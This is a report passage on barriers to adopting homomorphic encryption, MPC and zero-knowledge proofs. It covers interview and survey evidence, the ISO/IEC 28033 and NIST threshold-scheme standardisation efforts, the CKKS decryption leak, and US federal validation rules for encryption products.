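*Exploring Design and Governance Challenges in the Development of Privacy-Preserving Computation* (Agrawal, Binns and colleagues, 2021) is based on earlier, more technical interviews with nine experts, held in the spring and summer of 2020. Three were cryptography researchers, three worked in industry, two in policy and one in design. All had worked on projects involving homomorphic encryption, MPC or differential privacy, so they could describe problems that an outsider would not encounter.

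One researcher called homomorphic encryption "brittle", because a small change in its settings can ruin its speed or its security. With RSA, a much older encryption method, a developer mainly chooses the key length. Homomorphic encryption requires many more choices, and they affect one another. A developer who later changes a detail of the application may have to go through them all again.

The researchers also explained why better software would not easily solve this. A tool that hides the difficult choices from the developer loses much of the speed that comes from making them well. If it exposes them, the developer has to do the cryptographer's job, which one researcher compared to being handed transistors and told to build something. Another worried that general-purpose tools would perform so badly that developers would misjudge what the technology can do.

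Skills and speed are therefore hard to separate. *SoK*, a 2021 survey of FHE compilers, described a "vast gap" between the best published performance and what non-experts could achieve. It found that optimisation methods and best practices were scattered across papers or mentioned only in passing. A bank that says its prototype was too slow may have the same problem as one that says it has no experts. In such cases, written best practices could improve speed. This supports the claim that adoption needs best practices, but the usual split between technical and soft obstacles hides it.

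The industry interviewees also reported more ordinary problems. A consultant said that MPC could secure data exchange between clients but would not make their systems and data formats compatible. This also limits what a standard platform can do. Unlike the maker of a phone's operating system, who can decide how everything on the phone works, a consultant cannot tell clients how to store their data.

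Interviewees' opinions varied with their jobs. One policy expert thought the technology was already "definitely commercially deployable", and the researchers were generally confident about its future. People trying to apply it for companies were more frustrated, and one data scientist struggled to see how academic techniques would work on data collected over time. Nine interviews from 2020 cannot establish a general pattern, and Lohmöller and colleagues draw on the same interviews in their review, so the two sources are not independent.

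Later accounts from specialists also report both technical and human obstacles. For *The Challenges of Bringing Cryptography from Research Papers to Products*, a study of cryptography in general, Fischer, Trummová and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 people with at least ten years' experience. They found misunderstandings between the people involved, unclear responsibilities, conflicting incentives and poor usability. For ZKPs, which the Aachen review does not cover, *Zero-Knowledge Proof Frameworks* (2025) lists performance, usability and accessibility as the continuing challenges and reports that even experienced developers struggle with the poor documentation.

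*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) is more pessimistic about speed, and considers FHE far from practical for any job that takes more than a few milliseconds unencrypted, even with special hardware. The paper proposes a rival approach, so its assessment of FHE may be harsh. Its limit looks slightly too strict, since Google's recommender takes longer than that unencrypted and still runs fast enough under encryption on a GPU. Engineers who write about the cryptography put running time among the main obstacles, but studies of the businesses that might use it, such as the Aachen review, barely mention running time.

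### Canadian firms

For *Adopt a PET!*, Shafieinejad, He and Kacsmar (2025) asked 22 people working in Canadian industry six open-ended questions between May 2024 and January 2025. They recruited mainly through the mailing list of a non-profit institute whose contacts worked mostly in information technology, health and finance. After 16 replies, they added six people from different industries and roles in their own networks, and stopped when new answers raised no new themes. The survey was anonymous and collected no demographic details, so it cannot show how views differ by sector.

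The researchers deliberately did not tell participants what counts as a PET. When asked to name a privacy technology widely used in their industry, participants named ordinary encryption of stored or transmitted files, access controls and password managers, and one suggested DocuSign, a service for signing documents online. Nobody mentioned differential privacy or synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones), and the researchers could not tell whether the firms did not use them or the participants had not heard of them. When these participants said that a privacy technology should be affordable and easy to use, they may have been thinking of a password manager. Their answers are good evidence of what people in industry take the term to mean, but weak evidence of why firms don't use FHE.

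Seven of the 22 participants said that legal requirements encourage the use of PETs. But one participant had concluded from European data protection law that it was better to avoid collecting sensitive data. Others believed the rules did not cover their data, or relied on Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services to keep them compliant. These three responses all let a firm deal with the law without buying new cryptography. Most of the answers came in while Canada's parliament was considering a new privacy bill, which may have made participants more likely to think of regulation.

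Participants also wanted a PET itself to comply with the law, but gave few details of how they would check this unless the technology was already a "best practice". Recognised practice can therefore stand in for a legal and technical judgment that the firm cannot make. Some participants looked to large companies as guides. One assumed that such companies are "always rightly concerned about data privacy", and said that smaller firms have to explain to customers why they use technology that big corporations have not fully adopted.

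In the published version of the study, Shafieinejad and colleagues describe how this could become self-reinforcing. A major company promotes a PET, other firms come to regard it as good practice, and their customers begin to expect it elsewhere. If so, adoption by a few large firms creates the best practice, and the claim that adoption needs best practices would not hold for those firms, though it could still hold for later adopters. The 22 answers suggest this sequence but cannot confirm it, because the survey did not follow any technology over time.

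Firms may not read published guidance. The researchers cite a survey in which only one in four Canadian businesses had used the federal privacy commissioner's information and tools, despite knowing about them. One participant found government material far too advanced for the staff who had to apply it, and paid a consultant to translate it. The researchers propose that decision-makers' lack of awareness is a key barrier to adopting newer PETs. This is plausible given the technologies people named, but the researchers did not test whether better-informed firms adopt more PETs.

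### Buyers and sellers in the UK

On 20 February 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, held a workshop for potential buyers and sellers of PETs. The more than 30 participants included people from HSBC, Lloyds, the National Health Service and the police, along with lawyers, consultants and suppliers such as Duality and Inpher. The ICO's *Tackling barriers to privacy-enhancing technologies adoption* reports what they said.

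A survey before the event found that potential buyers, especially in the public sector, knew much less about PETs than suppliers did. The ICO considers this gap one of the most significant barriers. A hospital that cannot tell a sound encrypted service from a weak one, for example, has reason to distrust both, and the supplier of the sound one will struggle to charge more for it. Prices are also hard to compare because suppliers often bundle the software with other services.

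Buyers said that suppliers, for their part, did not understand the complicated systems their products had to fit into. Developers also promoted their products as a way to make people in the data harder to identify, and so to reduce the customer's legal duties. (Whether encrypted data still counts as personal data is a separate legal question.) But buyers often need to identify people again, for example to treat a patient. Teaching buyers about cryptography would not make these products meet that need.

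The workshop participants asked for standards, accreditation and certification schemes, case studies and affordable training. This is the clearest support so far for the middle version of the claim, that ordinary buyers will not adopt the cryptography without such help. These buyers cannot assess a product themselves, so they want somebody they trust to do it. Education could also lower adoption. One participant found the examples useful but, "now understanding the immaturity in the market", expected to be more hesitant about recommending PETs. If a product is not ready, this hesitancy is a good result.

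Buyers also said they were reluctant because PETs bring no immediate revenue, cost money to introduce and maintain, and were not being pushed by any regulator. Certification would not remove these obstacles. The report does not give the number of people who held each view, so it is unclear how much weight each reason deserves. Everyone had applied to attend, so organisations with no interest in PETs were presumably missing. The suppliers also had a commercial reason to blame slow sales on customers' lack of understanding rather than on their own products.

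### Differences between sectors

Public bodies elsewhere describe similar difficulties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Releases Report on the Adoption of Privacy Enhancing Technologies* summarises a study of US state education agencies, which found large gaps in technical knowledge, little awareness of relevant uses and a lack of formal guidance on the law. Successful use would also require substantial spending on infrastructure and continuing training, so an agency with a fixed budget may be unable to pay for the technology even if it understands it.

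Software developers seem more content. *From Regulation to Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers, almost all of whom worked for organisations with US headquarters. In the survey, 67% agreed that employees had enough privacy solutions, though this was one of the two statements with the least agreement. The survey's example of such solutions was anonymisation techniques, and the privacy practice that developers used most was restricting access to personal data. Like the Canadian participants, the developers may have been judging familiar tools. Eight of the 34 papers in the Aachen review describe complacency, the belief that existing measures are good enough, and people who believe that have little reason to investigate FHE.

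The carmakers' reasons are more commercial. Interviewees in automotive studies feared losing a competitive advantage to the companies they shared data with, and often considered MPC and homomorphic encryption "overkill". Medical practitioners judged the sensitivity of data mainly by the laws that cover it and left the technical details to IT staff. They preferred simpler tools because they wanted to be able to explain to patients where their data goes. Certification might satisfy these practitioners, but it would not remove the carmakers' concern about helping competitors.

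Only one of the 34 papers focuses on finance, although FHE can already handle fraud scoring for banks. This use would be one of the best tests of whether adoption needs standards, best practices and education, because FHE is fast enough for it and banks can afford it, but the business literature offers little evidence on it.

### From stated reasons to causes

Economists have met the same difficulty with other technologies. Statistics Canada's *Impediments to Advanced Technology Adoption for Canadian Manufacturers* (2001) found that firms already using advanced technology reported more obstacles than firms that did not. If those obstacles prevented adoption, users should have reported fewer. The study's explanation is that firms discover problems by trying to innovate, and that successful ones then solve them. It therefore warns against assuming that the obstacles reported in such surveys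 prevent adoption.

D'Este, Iammarino and colleagues (2012), in *What Hampers Innovation?*, distinguish two kinds of barrier that surveys tend to mix. A deterring barrier stops a firm from trying, while a revealed barrier is one that a firm notices because it is trying. Their data on 12,024 UK firms show signs of both. Among firms with no innovation activities, 30.7% called cost an important barrier, compared with 29.0% of firms with one or two kinds of activity and 42.8% of the most active group, with five to seven. Cost evidently did not prevent the most active firms from innovating, although it may have deterred some of the inactive ones.

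Survey results also depend on which firms are sampled. A firm that doesn't want to innovate may report no obstacles because it has never tried. Including many such firms can make obstacles and innovation appear positively correlated, even if the obstacles hinder innovation. D'Este and colleagues therefore argue for separating firms that don't want to innovate from those that want to but can't. The PET studies rarely make this distinction. A retailer with no sensitive data to share and a hospital that has abandoned an encrypted project are both non-users, but only the hospital can say much about what stops adoption.

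Obstacles to PETs also tend to come one after another. Shafieinejad and colleagues pieced together a typical decision process from their participants' answers. A firm notices a need, looks for solutions, compares them, gives one initial approval and then tests it. A firm that has never heard of FHE drops out near the start and will report a lack of information, if it reports anything. It would not discover that a model takes 20 minutes to respond until the test. Counting mentions across all firms therefore gives more weight to early obstacles, and it cannot show how many firms would complete the process if those obstacles were removed.

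Stated reasons are still fairly direct evidence of what people know, as when they say they don't know what a technology does or cannot compare two products. The Canadian answers and the UK workshop make it plausible that many ordinary buyers never get as far as considering speed. Faster chips alone would change little for those organisations, at least until a supplier they already trust offers the cryptography as part of a product. Even if they understood it, they might not buy it, as the hesitant UK participant shows.

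A better test would compare organisations with the same need and similar budgets, some with access to a standard or to training and some without, to see which reached routine use. Lohmöller and colleagues found no such comparison. The studies they reviewed each cover a single point in time, and the reviewers write that the "exact inhibitors remain unclear".

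## How standards for encrypted computation are written and what they settle

Buyers at the UK workshop asked for standards, but the Aachen reviewers found no agreement on what such standards should cover. In cryptography, a standard describes a method precisely enough for two teams to build compatible versions independently, and it sets out the conditions under which experts consider the method secure. It doesn't make the method faster, and testing and certification are still needed to show that a particular product follows it. A standard helps a hospital or bank because experts have already made some of the judgments that it cannot make itself.

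### What a standard fixes

A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) runs the main formal effort to standardize FHE. In 2021 Laine and Cammarota, who led the project, promised security definitions, specifications of four encryption schemes, test vectors and parameters. An earlier ISO/IEC standard for simpler schemes, *IT Security techniques — Encryption algorithms — Part 6* (2019), assigns an identifier to each method. Each of these elements could reduce a different risk for a hospital that buys an encrypted service.

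| Element | What it settles | How it could help the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Security definition | What an attacker may see and do, and what must stay hidden | The hospital can check whether the definition matches the way it will use the service |
| Algorithm | The steps for making keys, encrypting, computing and decrypting | Outside experts can study one public design instead of many private ones |
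| Parameters | The sizes of the numbers in the scheme | A supplier cannot quietly weaken the encryption to gain speed |
| Test vectors | Sample inputs and the outputs they should produce | A laboratory can catch mistakes in the supplier's program |
| Formats and identifiers | How to lay out and label keys and ciphertexts | The hospital can change suppliers more easily |

A program can pass a test based on test vectors and still generate its random numbers badly in daily use. FHE encryption uses fresh random numbers every time, but a repeatable test has to set those numbers in advance, so it doesn't check how the program generates them.

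Formats matter more for FHE than for ordinary encryption because evaluation keys are so large. If each supplier uses its own format, a customer who switches has to create and upload a new set of keys. A common format would avoid some of this work, although a different model may still need keys for different rotations.

### How to choose FHE parameters

The four main FHE schemes all rely on equations of the form *b* = *a*·*s* + *e* mod *q*, where *s* is the secret key, *a* is random and *e* is the small error, as in the CKKS recipe described earlier. The minus sign in that recipe does not affect security. Each polynomial has *n* coefficients, where *n* is the ring dimension.

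An attacker sees *a* and *b* and wants to find *s*. Without the error, the formula would give *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, which a computer can easily solve by elimination, the method schools teach for two equations. With the error, elimination fails because each step multiplies equations by large numbers, which multiplies their errors too. The errors soon spread over the whole range from 0 to *q* − 1, making the solution useless.

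Attackers therefore look for combinations of equations that need only small multipliers, so that the combined error stays well below *q*. A larger *q* lets them use larger multipliers, because the same error is then a smaller fraction of *q*. A larger *n* makes good combinations harder to find. A designer who increases *q* therefore has to increase *n* as well.

Deeper computations need a larger *q* because each multiplication uses up part of it. HomomorphicEncryption.org, a consortium of companies, universities and government bodies, publishes tables showing how large *q* may safely be. The consortium's *Homomorphic Encryption Standard* (2018), by Albrecht, Chase and colleagues, allows a *q* of up to 218 bits when *n* = 8,192 for 128-bit security, meaning the best known attack would take about 2¹²⁸ steps. The limit is 152 bits for 192-bit security and 118 for 256-bit security. These figures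 apply to attackers without a quantum computer and to secret keys whose coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1.

Suppose a CKKS program needs 60 bits of *q* for the final answer, 60 for the evaluation keys and 40 for each successive multiplication. A program with *d* successive multiplications then needs 120 + 40*d* bits.

- Two multiplications need 200 bits, which is within the 218-bit limit.
- Three need 240 bits, which is over the limit. The designer has to double *n* to 16,384, for which the tables allow 438 bits.

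A ciphertext consists of two polynomials and doesn't include the 60 bits reserved for evaluation keys. With two multiplications, it takes up 2 × 8,192 × 140 bits, or about 287 kilobytes. With three, it takes up 2 × 16,384 × 180 bits, or about 737 kilobytes. The extra multiplication makes the ciphertext over two and a half times as large, and the server does more work on it at every step.

A supplier under pressure to be fast could keep *n* at 8,192 and carry out the third multiplication anyway. The service would run faster and still give correct answers, so a customer would notice nothing wrong. With a published table, a hospital's IT department can ask the supplier for *n*, *q* and the type of secret key, then look up the limit without understanding the attacks. Parameters are probably the part of a standard that helps a non-expert buyer most directly.

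A larger safety margin, however, leaves less room for computation. At 192-bit security the same row allows only 152 bits, which leaves 32 bits after the fixed 120, too few for even one multiplication. Designers therefore have a strong reason to choose parameters close to the limit, where a modest improvement in attacks can make them unsafe.

### A security definition that missed an attack

Good parameters don't protect data if the security definition leaves out something an attacker can see. The usual definition for public-key FHE is a game in which the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them and guesses which it is. A scheme passes if no practical attacker can do noticeably better than chance, and CKKS does so with suitable parameters.

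The attacker in this game never sees a decrypted result. In an exact scheme this hardly matters, because an attacker who knows the messages and the function could work out the result anyway. But CKKS results are approximate. OpenMined's *CKKS explained, Part 3* gives the example of encrypting 2 and 3, adding the ciphertexts and decrypting 4.99 or 5.01. The deviation comes from the error that protects the secret key, so anyone who sees the unrounded result learns something about that error.

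A toy version with single numbers modulo 97 shows the danger. The secret key is *s* = 5 and the random number is *a* = 23. The hospital encrypts the message 20 with an error of 1, so *b* = −23 × 5 + 20 + 1 = −94, which is 3 modulo 97. To decrypt, the hospital computes 23 × 5 + 3 = 118, which is 21 modulo 97 and close enough to 20.

Now suppose the hospital tells the company that the answer was 21. The company already has *a* and *b*, so it can solve 23*s* + 3 = 21 modulo 97. The only solution is 5, the secret key. If the hospital had rounded the answer to 20, the company would have solved 23*s* + 3 = 20 and got 64, which is wrong. In this small example the company could also try nearby answers, but with a real ciphertext it would have to guess thousands of errors at once.

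Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, exploited this weakness to recover secret keys from widely used CKKS software. They proposed a stricter definition of security, in which the attacker also sees the decrypted results of honest computations, and plain CKKS does not meet it. The developers of the affected libraries introduced countermeasures, such as adding fresh noise to a result before anyone shares it, which makes the result somewhat less precise.

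A hospital that keeps its predictions to itself is safe from this attack, because the company never sees them. When two businesses analyze data together, both want the result, so the one holding the key has to send the result to the one that did the computation. If a standard had adopted only the usual definition of security, these businesses could have concluded from it that CKKS was secure, even though that definition doesn't cover sharing the result, the step that exposes the key.

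### ISO/IEC's five-part standard

Laine (2020) announced in *ISO/IEC standardization path*, a message to the HomomorphicEncryption.org mailing list, that the ISO/IEC cryptography group had agreed to study FHE for six months. By September the group's experts were content with BGV and BFV, two schemes for exact arithmetic on whole numbers, but some opposed CKKS.

Participants disagreed about the reason. Rosario Cammarota of Intel told the list that the Canadian delegate had said "I don't want CKKS". The delegate, Jonathan Hammell, denied this and said the concern had been maturity. The group requires an algorithm to have been public for some time before standardisation, and the proposal cited a CKKS paper from 2018 instead of an earlier version. Hammell also objected that the community's recommended FHE parameters had changed between a 2017 paper and its later standard. He suspected that the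 designers had left too little room for small improvements in attacks in order to gain efficiency.

Another participant, Ilia Iliashenko, raised the leak in CKKS decryption in the same thread in November 2020, but knew of nobody who had exploited it. A different participant doubted that the error depended on the secret key. Li and Micciancio released their attack the following month. The attack justified Hammell's caution, although Hammell had cited the scheme's age rather than the leak.

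In April 2021 the group unanimously recommended a full project. Laine and Cammarota expected it to take three years and to become Part 8 of ISO/IEC 18033, an existing series on encryption. The single document would cover BGV, BFV, CKKS and TFHE, with parameters chosen to resist both classical and quantum attacks. But ISO/IEC deleted the project on 17 July 2023, and that December work began on a new five-part series, ISO/IEC 28033.

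ISO/IEC's *Information security — Fully homomorphic encryption — Part 1* covers definitions, formats, security models and the mathematical problems that security depends on. Part 2 specifies BGV and BFV, Part 3 specifies CKKS, and Part 4 specifies TFHE and related schemes that compute by looking up results in encrypted tables. Parts 2 to 4 also cover how to choose parameters for various security levels. Part 5 describes how to convert ciphertexts from one scheme to another without decrypting them.

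A document normally passes through a working draft, a draft standard and a final draft. National standards bodies vote on the last two, and each needs approval from at least 75% of the members that vote (ISO, 2026).

| Part | Subject | Last recorded step by mid-2026 | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definitions and security models | Vote closed, December 2025 | Draft |
| 2 | BGV and BFV | Vote closed, first half of 2026 | Draft |
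| 3 | CKKS | Draft vote closed, March 2026 | Final draft |
| 4 | TFHE and related schemes | Registered for final approval | Final draft |
| 5 | Switching between schemes | Comment period closed, August 2025 | Working draft |

By mid-2026, more than five years after the three-year plan, ISO/IEC had published none of the parts. CKKS had moved ahead of BGV and BFV, even though it had met the most resistance in 2020 and they had met almost none. This helps AI, where CKKS matters most, but the CKKS part is of little use to a buyer without Part 1, which contains the definitions and security models. Part 4 also needed a second draft before it could advance.

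Part 5, the least advanced part, may also be important for AI. For example, Yu and colleagues' ROSETTA speeds up encrypted division by switching from CKKS to TFHE. A supplier that wanted to follow only published standards would have to wait for Part 5 to be published before using that kind of technique.

Simpler encryption has had a standard for much longer. ISO/IEC 18033-6, published in 2019 and confirmed in 2024, covers exponential ElGamal and Paillier encryption. Both allow a server to add encrypted numbers and to multiply an encrypted number by a known one, but not to multiply two encrypted numbers. With Paillier encryption, a company could compute a simple risk score such as 3 × (missed payments) + 2 × (recent loans) without seeing a customer's figures. It could not run an ordinary neural network this way, because the steps between layers need more than weighted sums. The lack of a standard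 therefore doesn't explain why a firm that needs only encrypted totals or linear scores still doesn't use the method.

A standard for an algorithm also doesn't answer all of a hospital's practical questions. On 29 September 2026 ISO approved work on a document that addresses some of them, *Genomics informatics — Privacy-Preserving Computation on Encrypted Genomic Data using Homomorphic Encryption*. The work has barely begun. The document will explain how to prepare and encode clinical genomic data, analyse it under encryption and include the decrypted results in a clinical report. It leaves algorithms, parameters and key management to other standards, so it will depend on work such as ISO/IEC 28033. This guidance is closer to what people usually mean by best practices than a standard for an algorithm is.

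### NIST's call for candidates

The US standards agency is taking a more exploratory approach. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited researchers to submit designs for public examination. A threshold scheme divides a secret key among several parties, who can use it together without any of them ever holding the whole key.

Threshold FHE would help hospitals that want to train a model on their combined encrypted records. The hospitals would have to cooperate to decrypt anything, so they could agree to decrypt only the finished model. With ordinary FHE, whoever held the secret key could decrypt every hospital's data. The call also accepts ordinary FHE schemes, zero-knowledge proofs and supporting components.

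The process has three phases. In the first, a team submits a preview of up to six pages and gives a public talk about what it plans to submit, so that other researchers can suggest changes or join the team. In the second, the team submits a full package containing a technical specification with a security analysis, open-source code, a performance report and a list of the relevant patents it knows of. In the third, NIST posts the accepted packages for public analysis, holds seminars and collects comments.

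NIST discourages submissions of purely theoretical interest. A team has to believe that its scheme is secure, feasible and likely to find real use, even if only in a niche. A team should not submit a scheme that it cannot implement at the minimum security level.

The original timetable put the deadline for full packages at 19 October 2026 and NIST's first report in about 2027. *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (Brandão, 2026) announced that 23 teams had sent 26 previews in the first round. The total was 60 by the end of the third round. NIST decided to confirm the package deadlines only after that round's talks, which finished on 13 October, so the original deadline no longer held.

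Most of the 60 previews focus on something other than encrypted AI. Forty include a digital signature scheme, and only five are in the FHE category. Two of those five disclose patents or pending patents that may apply. Buyers and software developers would want to know this early, because a public specification doesn't by itself give anyone permission to use a patented method.

The Threshold Call will end in a report that describes the candidates and considers whether NIST should examine some of them more closely. It will not select a winner or produce new standards, as NIST's post-quantum competition did. Teams can choose their own tests, numbers of parties and security models, and NIST deliberately set no rigid criteria for comparing the candidates. Brandão and Peralta leave open the question of "What and when to standardize or recommend?" An organisation waiting for a NIST standard for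 FHE will therefore have to wait for at least one further process after the report.

The packages could still be useful sooner. Open-source code, performance measurements and patent notes in a common structure would let developers build on the candidates and outside experts look for weaknesses in them. The packages would help a hospital without cryptographers much less, because it would still have to decide which candidate to trust.

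### Community, MPC and internet standards

Developers began coordinating without waiting for ISO or NIST. In *The HomomorphicEncryption.org Community and the Applied Fully Homomorphic Encryption Standardization Efforts*, Rohloff (2023) describes the consortium's security settings as widely cited and generally agreed, and says they heavily influenced the ISO draft. Rohloff helps run the consortium and works for Duality, which sells encrypted computing, so this assessment is not independent. But Hammell's objection in 2020 shows that ISO experts were examining the consortium's parameters.

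Cammarota and Jung Hee Cheon, one of the inventors of CKKS, were editors of the original ISO project, and both sit on the consortium's steering committee. This overlap makes the two sets of documents less likely to contradict each other, but a buyer shouldn't count them as two independent endorsements. The independent check comes mainly from the national bodies that comment and vote. At the *9th HomomorphicEncryption.org Standards Meeting*, in Seoul in March 2026, the consortium had working groups on security, on use cases and benchmarking, and on FHE systems. Benchmarking is a sensible addition because published speeds are hard to compare.

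MPC standards are further along at ISO than FHE standards. Laine argued in 2020 that FHE belonged there partly because ISO/IEC already had standards on secret sharing and MPC. Part 1 of ISO/IEC 4922, published in 2023, covers general concepts of MPC, and Part 2, published in 2024, covers methods based on secret sharing. These standards can help a hospital confirm that a protocol splits and combines data correctly, but they cannot rule out collusion between the companies running the servers.

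ZKProof, an open initiative, has maintained a community reference document for zero-knowledge proofs since 2019. Five of the previews in NIST's call also include such proofs, but the call concentrates on proofs about secrets such as private keys and signatures. Proving that a company ran an audited neural network on a particular input is a much larger task, and a standard for proving knowledge of a key would not settle how to do it.

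Internet standards deal with a different problem, which is that a server can see which network address sent an encrypted query, and when, even if it cannot read the query. Oblivious HTTP, which the IETF published in 2024, sends encrypted requests through a relay. The relay can see the sender's address but cannot read the request, and the destination server receives the request without the address. The IETF has also worked on a protocol that brings the simplest form of MPC to the public internet by having two servers add up secret-shared reports from many devices.

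### Whether to standardise early

The strongest practical reason to standardise early is that people are already choosing schemes and parameters. In the 2020 mailing-list thread, one participant pointed out that machine learning had made CKKS the most popular scheme, and predicted that postponing its standardisation would reduce users' confidence and lead developers to build incompatible versions. Organisations that need encrypted computation may not wait for an ISO standard, and those that go ahead are better off taking parameters from a good table than having a programmer guess them.

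The consortium's free tables already meet part of this need, and an ISO standard would mainly add recognition. Laine's first reason for going to ISO was that its standards are "broadly recognized internationally", which matters to a purchasing department that would not accept a consortium's document. This supports the middle version of the claim, that ordinary buyers need standards more than expert firms do. But ISO/IEC had not published its FHE standard by mid-2026, so nobody could yet observe whether it makes these buyers more willing to purchase.

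Cammarota (2023), in *Efforts on Standardizing Fully Homomorphic Encryption at ISO/IEC*, also treats standards as only part of the answer. He lists three reasons for slow adoption: the slowness of encrypted computation, a shortage of tools that convert programs automatically, and a lack of standards and best practices for secure use. He lists speed first, although he was editing the standard and had reason to emphasise the lack of one.

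Opponents of early standards can point to how much the field has changed. In 2020 Iliashenko asked why the ISO proposal left out TFHE, which he thought was the most suitable scheme at the time. The project later added TFHE, then a separate part on switching between schemes. A standard completed in 2020 might have left out both techniques, which developers now use for language models. It might also have approved CKKS under a definition that did not account for Li and Micciancio's attack.

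Some advances leave a standard valid, though. A specification of CKKS defines what the operations must compute, and developers remain free to make them faster. Much of the recent speed-up in encrypted inference came from better software and needed no new encryption scheme. The case for waiting to standardize is therefore stronger for security definitions and new conversion techniques than for the basic arithmetic of BGV, which dates from 2011.

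Committees are slow partly for good reasons. Hammell complained that the FHE team had twice tried to go straight to a draft standard, and insisted on another six months so that national experts could examine the exact algorithms and parameters. The extra time was useful, because the attack on CKKS became public during it. The whole delay from 2021 to 2026 is harder to justify this way, since the CKKS leak was known before the full project started.

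Part 1 of ISO/IEC 28033 also explicitly excludes checking that the server computed the right function, which many buyers of encrypted AI would expect the standard to cover. NIST's call doesn't require this check either. In *FHE category (S5) in the Threshold Call*, Brandao (2025) told prospective teams that they need not offer verifiable FHE and may assume that the input ciphertexts were produced honestly. Both decisions are reasonable, because efficient proofs of correct computation are still immature and waiting for them would delay everything else. But a company could follow every part of ISO/IEC 28033 and still run a cheaper model than the one its customer paid for, so buyers who treat compliance as proof of correct results would be less careful than they should be.

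Parameters pose the hardest timing problem because a single research result can make them unsafe. BGV, BFV, CKKS and TFHE all depend on closely related mathematical problems, so a major advance against those problems, by a person or an AI system, could affect every scheme in the series at once. Having several standardised schemes gives little protection against that. Parameters that only just meet the 128-bit limit could fall below it after even a small advance.

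This is a reason to make published parameters easy to replace. Withholding them would not help, because developers would still have to choose parameters and would be exposed to the same attack. The consortium can revise its tables without an international vote, whereas ISO/IEC has put parameter selection in the same documents as the algorithms. The American National Standards Institute's *Preparing for Quantum* (2026) reports that the institute is considering how to coordinate standards for cryptographic agility, the ability to update encryption quickly without rebuilding the systems that depend on it.

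Agility is unusually difficult with FHE. If a new attack forced a service to double *n*, its users would have to create new secret keys and upload larger evaluation keys, and the service would have to adapt its model to the new settings. For services with the largest keys, changing one row of a table could require each user to spend hours uploading. An attacker who had copied the old ciphertexts could still try to decrypt them.

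## How product testing and government purchasing rules decide what can be bought

A standard describes a method, but a buyer also needs to know that a particular product implements it correctly. Private hospitals and banks can usually decide how much proof they want. US federal agencies have less choice, because where they require encryption, only products that a government programme has validated meet the requirement. That programme has no approved FHE scheme to test products against, so the lack of a standard can block a federal purchase even when the technology is fast enough.

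### From approved algorithm to purchase

Suppose a veterans' hospital, which the US government runs, wants an outside company's model to read its scans. The encryption that protects the scans would normally go through these steps:

1. NIST approves the algorithm. Its approved methods include AES, which encrypts most stored files and web traffic, but no scheme for FHE, general-purpose MPC or general-purpose ZKPs.
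2. The vendor shows that its program computes the algorithm correctly. A NIST server supplies test inputs and checks the outputs.
3. An independent, accredited laboratory tests the cryptographic module, which is the software or hardware that handles the keys and runs the algorithms. As NIST (2016) explains, the vendor hires the laboratory and gives it the module and its documentation. The current requirements are in a federal standard called FIPS 140-3.
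4. NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which run the programme together, review the laboratory's results and issue a certificate, usually for five years.
5. If the product is a cloud service, it also goes through FedRAMP, the US government's security review for such services.
6. The hospital checks the certificate and buys the product.

The second and third steps catch different mistakes. A program can compute AES correctly and still leave keys in memory after use, so the laboratory also checks how the module stores and erases keys and whether it shuts down when a self-test fails.

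For the last step, NIST advises buyers to ask the vendor for a signed letter that gives the certificate number and confirms that the validated module provides all the cryptographic services in the product. An FHE supplier could not honestly sign such a letter, because homomorphic encryption is one of those services and no validated module provides it.

A hospital administrator could easily confuse three terms that vendors use. A "validated" module has a certificate. "FIPS 140-3 Inside" means that a product contains a validated module, but NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. "FIPS 140-3 compliant" means only that the vendor believes its product meets the requirements. NIST lets vendors use this last term, but FedRAMP (2025) forbids cloud providers to call themselves "FIPS compliant" in their submissions because the phrase is ambiguous.

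### When unvalidated cryptography counts as plaintext

According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, if an agency specifies that data needs cryptographic protection, a validated module must provide it. The government treats data protected by any other cryptography as "unprotected plaintext". The rule applies to federal agencies and to systems that contractors run for them, but not to private companies in general.

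The rule doesn't ban FHE outright. Suppose the veterans' hospital encrypts a scan with FHE and sends the ciphertext over an ordinary encrypted connection to the company, which stores it on an encrypted disk. Validated modules can handle both the connection and the disk, so approved encryption protects the scan from a thief who taps the line or steals the disk. But the company has to remove those outer layers before it can compute on the ciphertext, and then only FHE prevents it from seeing the scan. Under the rule, the hospital has to treat the company as if it could read the scan.

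The purchase therefore depends on whether the hospital may show the company the scan without FHE. If it may, the FHE is optional, and FedRAMP's 2025 policy allows such extra layers. When several layers of encryption protect the same data, it may be enough for one of them to use a validated module, and the provider should document the others as going beyond the requirement. If the hospital may not show the company the scan, the FHE is required to protect it, and the rule blocks the purchase.

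The same reasoning applies to MPC and ZKPs. The table shows how the rule would probably work in six cases, though an agency's own security officials would decide.

| Use | What the unapproved method protects | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| FHE in a cloud already cleared to hold readable scans | Scans, as an extra layer | Permitted |
| FHE at a company that may not see the scans | Scans, with no other protection from the company | Blocked |
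| MPC on servers that are each cleared to hold all the records | Records, as an extra layer | Permitted |
| MPC on servers whose operators may not see the records | Records, with no other protection from colluding operators | Blocked |
| ZKP that an audited model produced a result | The company's model, which is not federal data | Permitted |
| ZKP in place of a required login or signature | Access to a federal system | Blocked |

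The ISO/IEC standards for MPC don't change the fourth case, because NIST keeps its own list of approved algorithms. The fifth case is the most promising for AI. An agency that wants evidence about which model it is using can accept a ZKP in addition to its normal security measures, provided the company may see the agency's input. Producing such proofs for large models is still technically difficult.

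A supplier might try to satisfy the rule by putting approved encryption inside the FHE. The hospital would encrypt the scan with AES, then send the AES key encrypted under FHE, and the company would remove the AES layer without seeing the scan. Cryptographers call this transciphering and use it to reduce how much data the user has to upload. It doesn't solve the problem here, because anyone who broke the FHE would get the AES key and could then decrypt the scan.

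The rule thus permits FHE mainly where it is least valuable. By Kun's rules of thumb, an agency that can't share its data has the most to gain from FHE, but the rule doesn't allow that agency to rely on it. An agency that is already allowed to share its data could still use FHE to guard against a dishonest employee at the cloud provider, but its computations would run much more slowly, and it would get no credit under the rule for using FHE.

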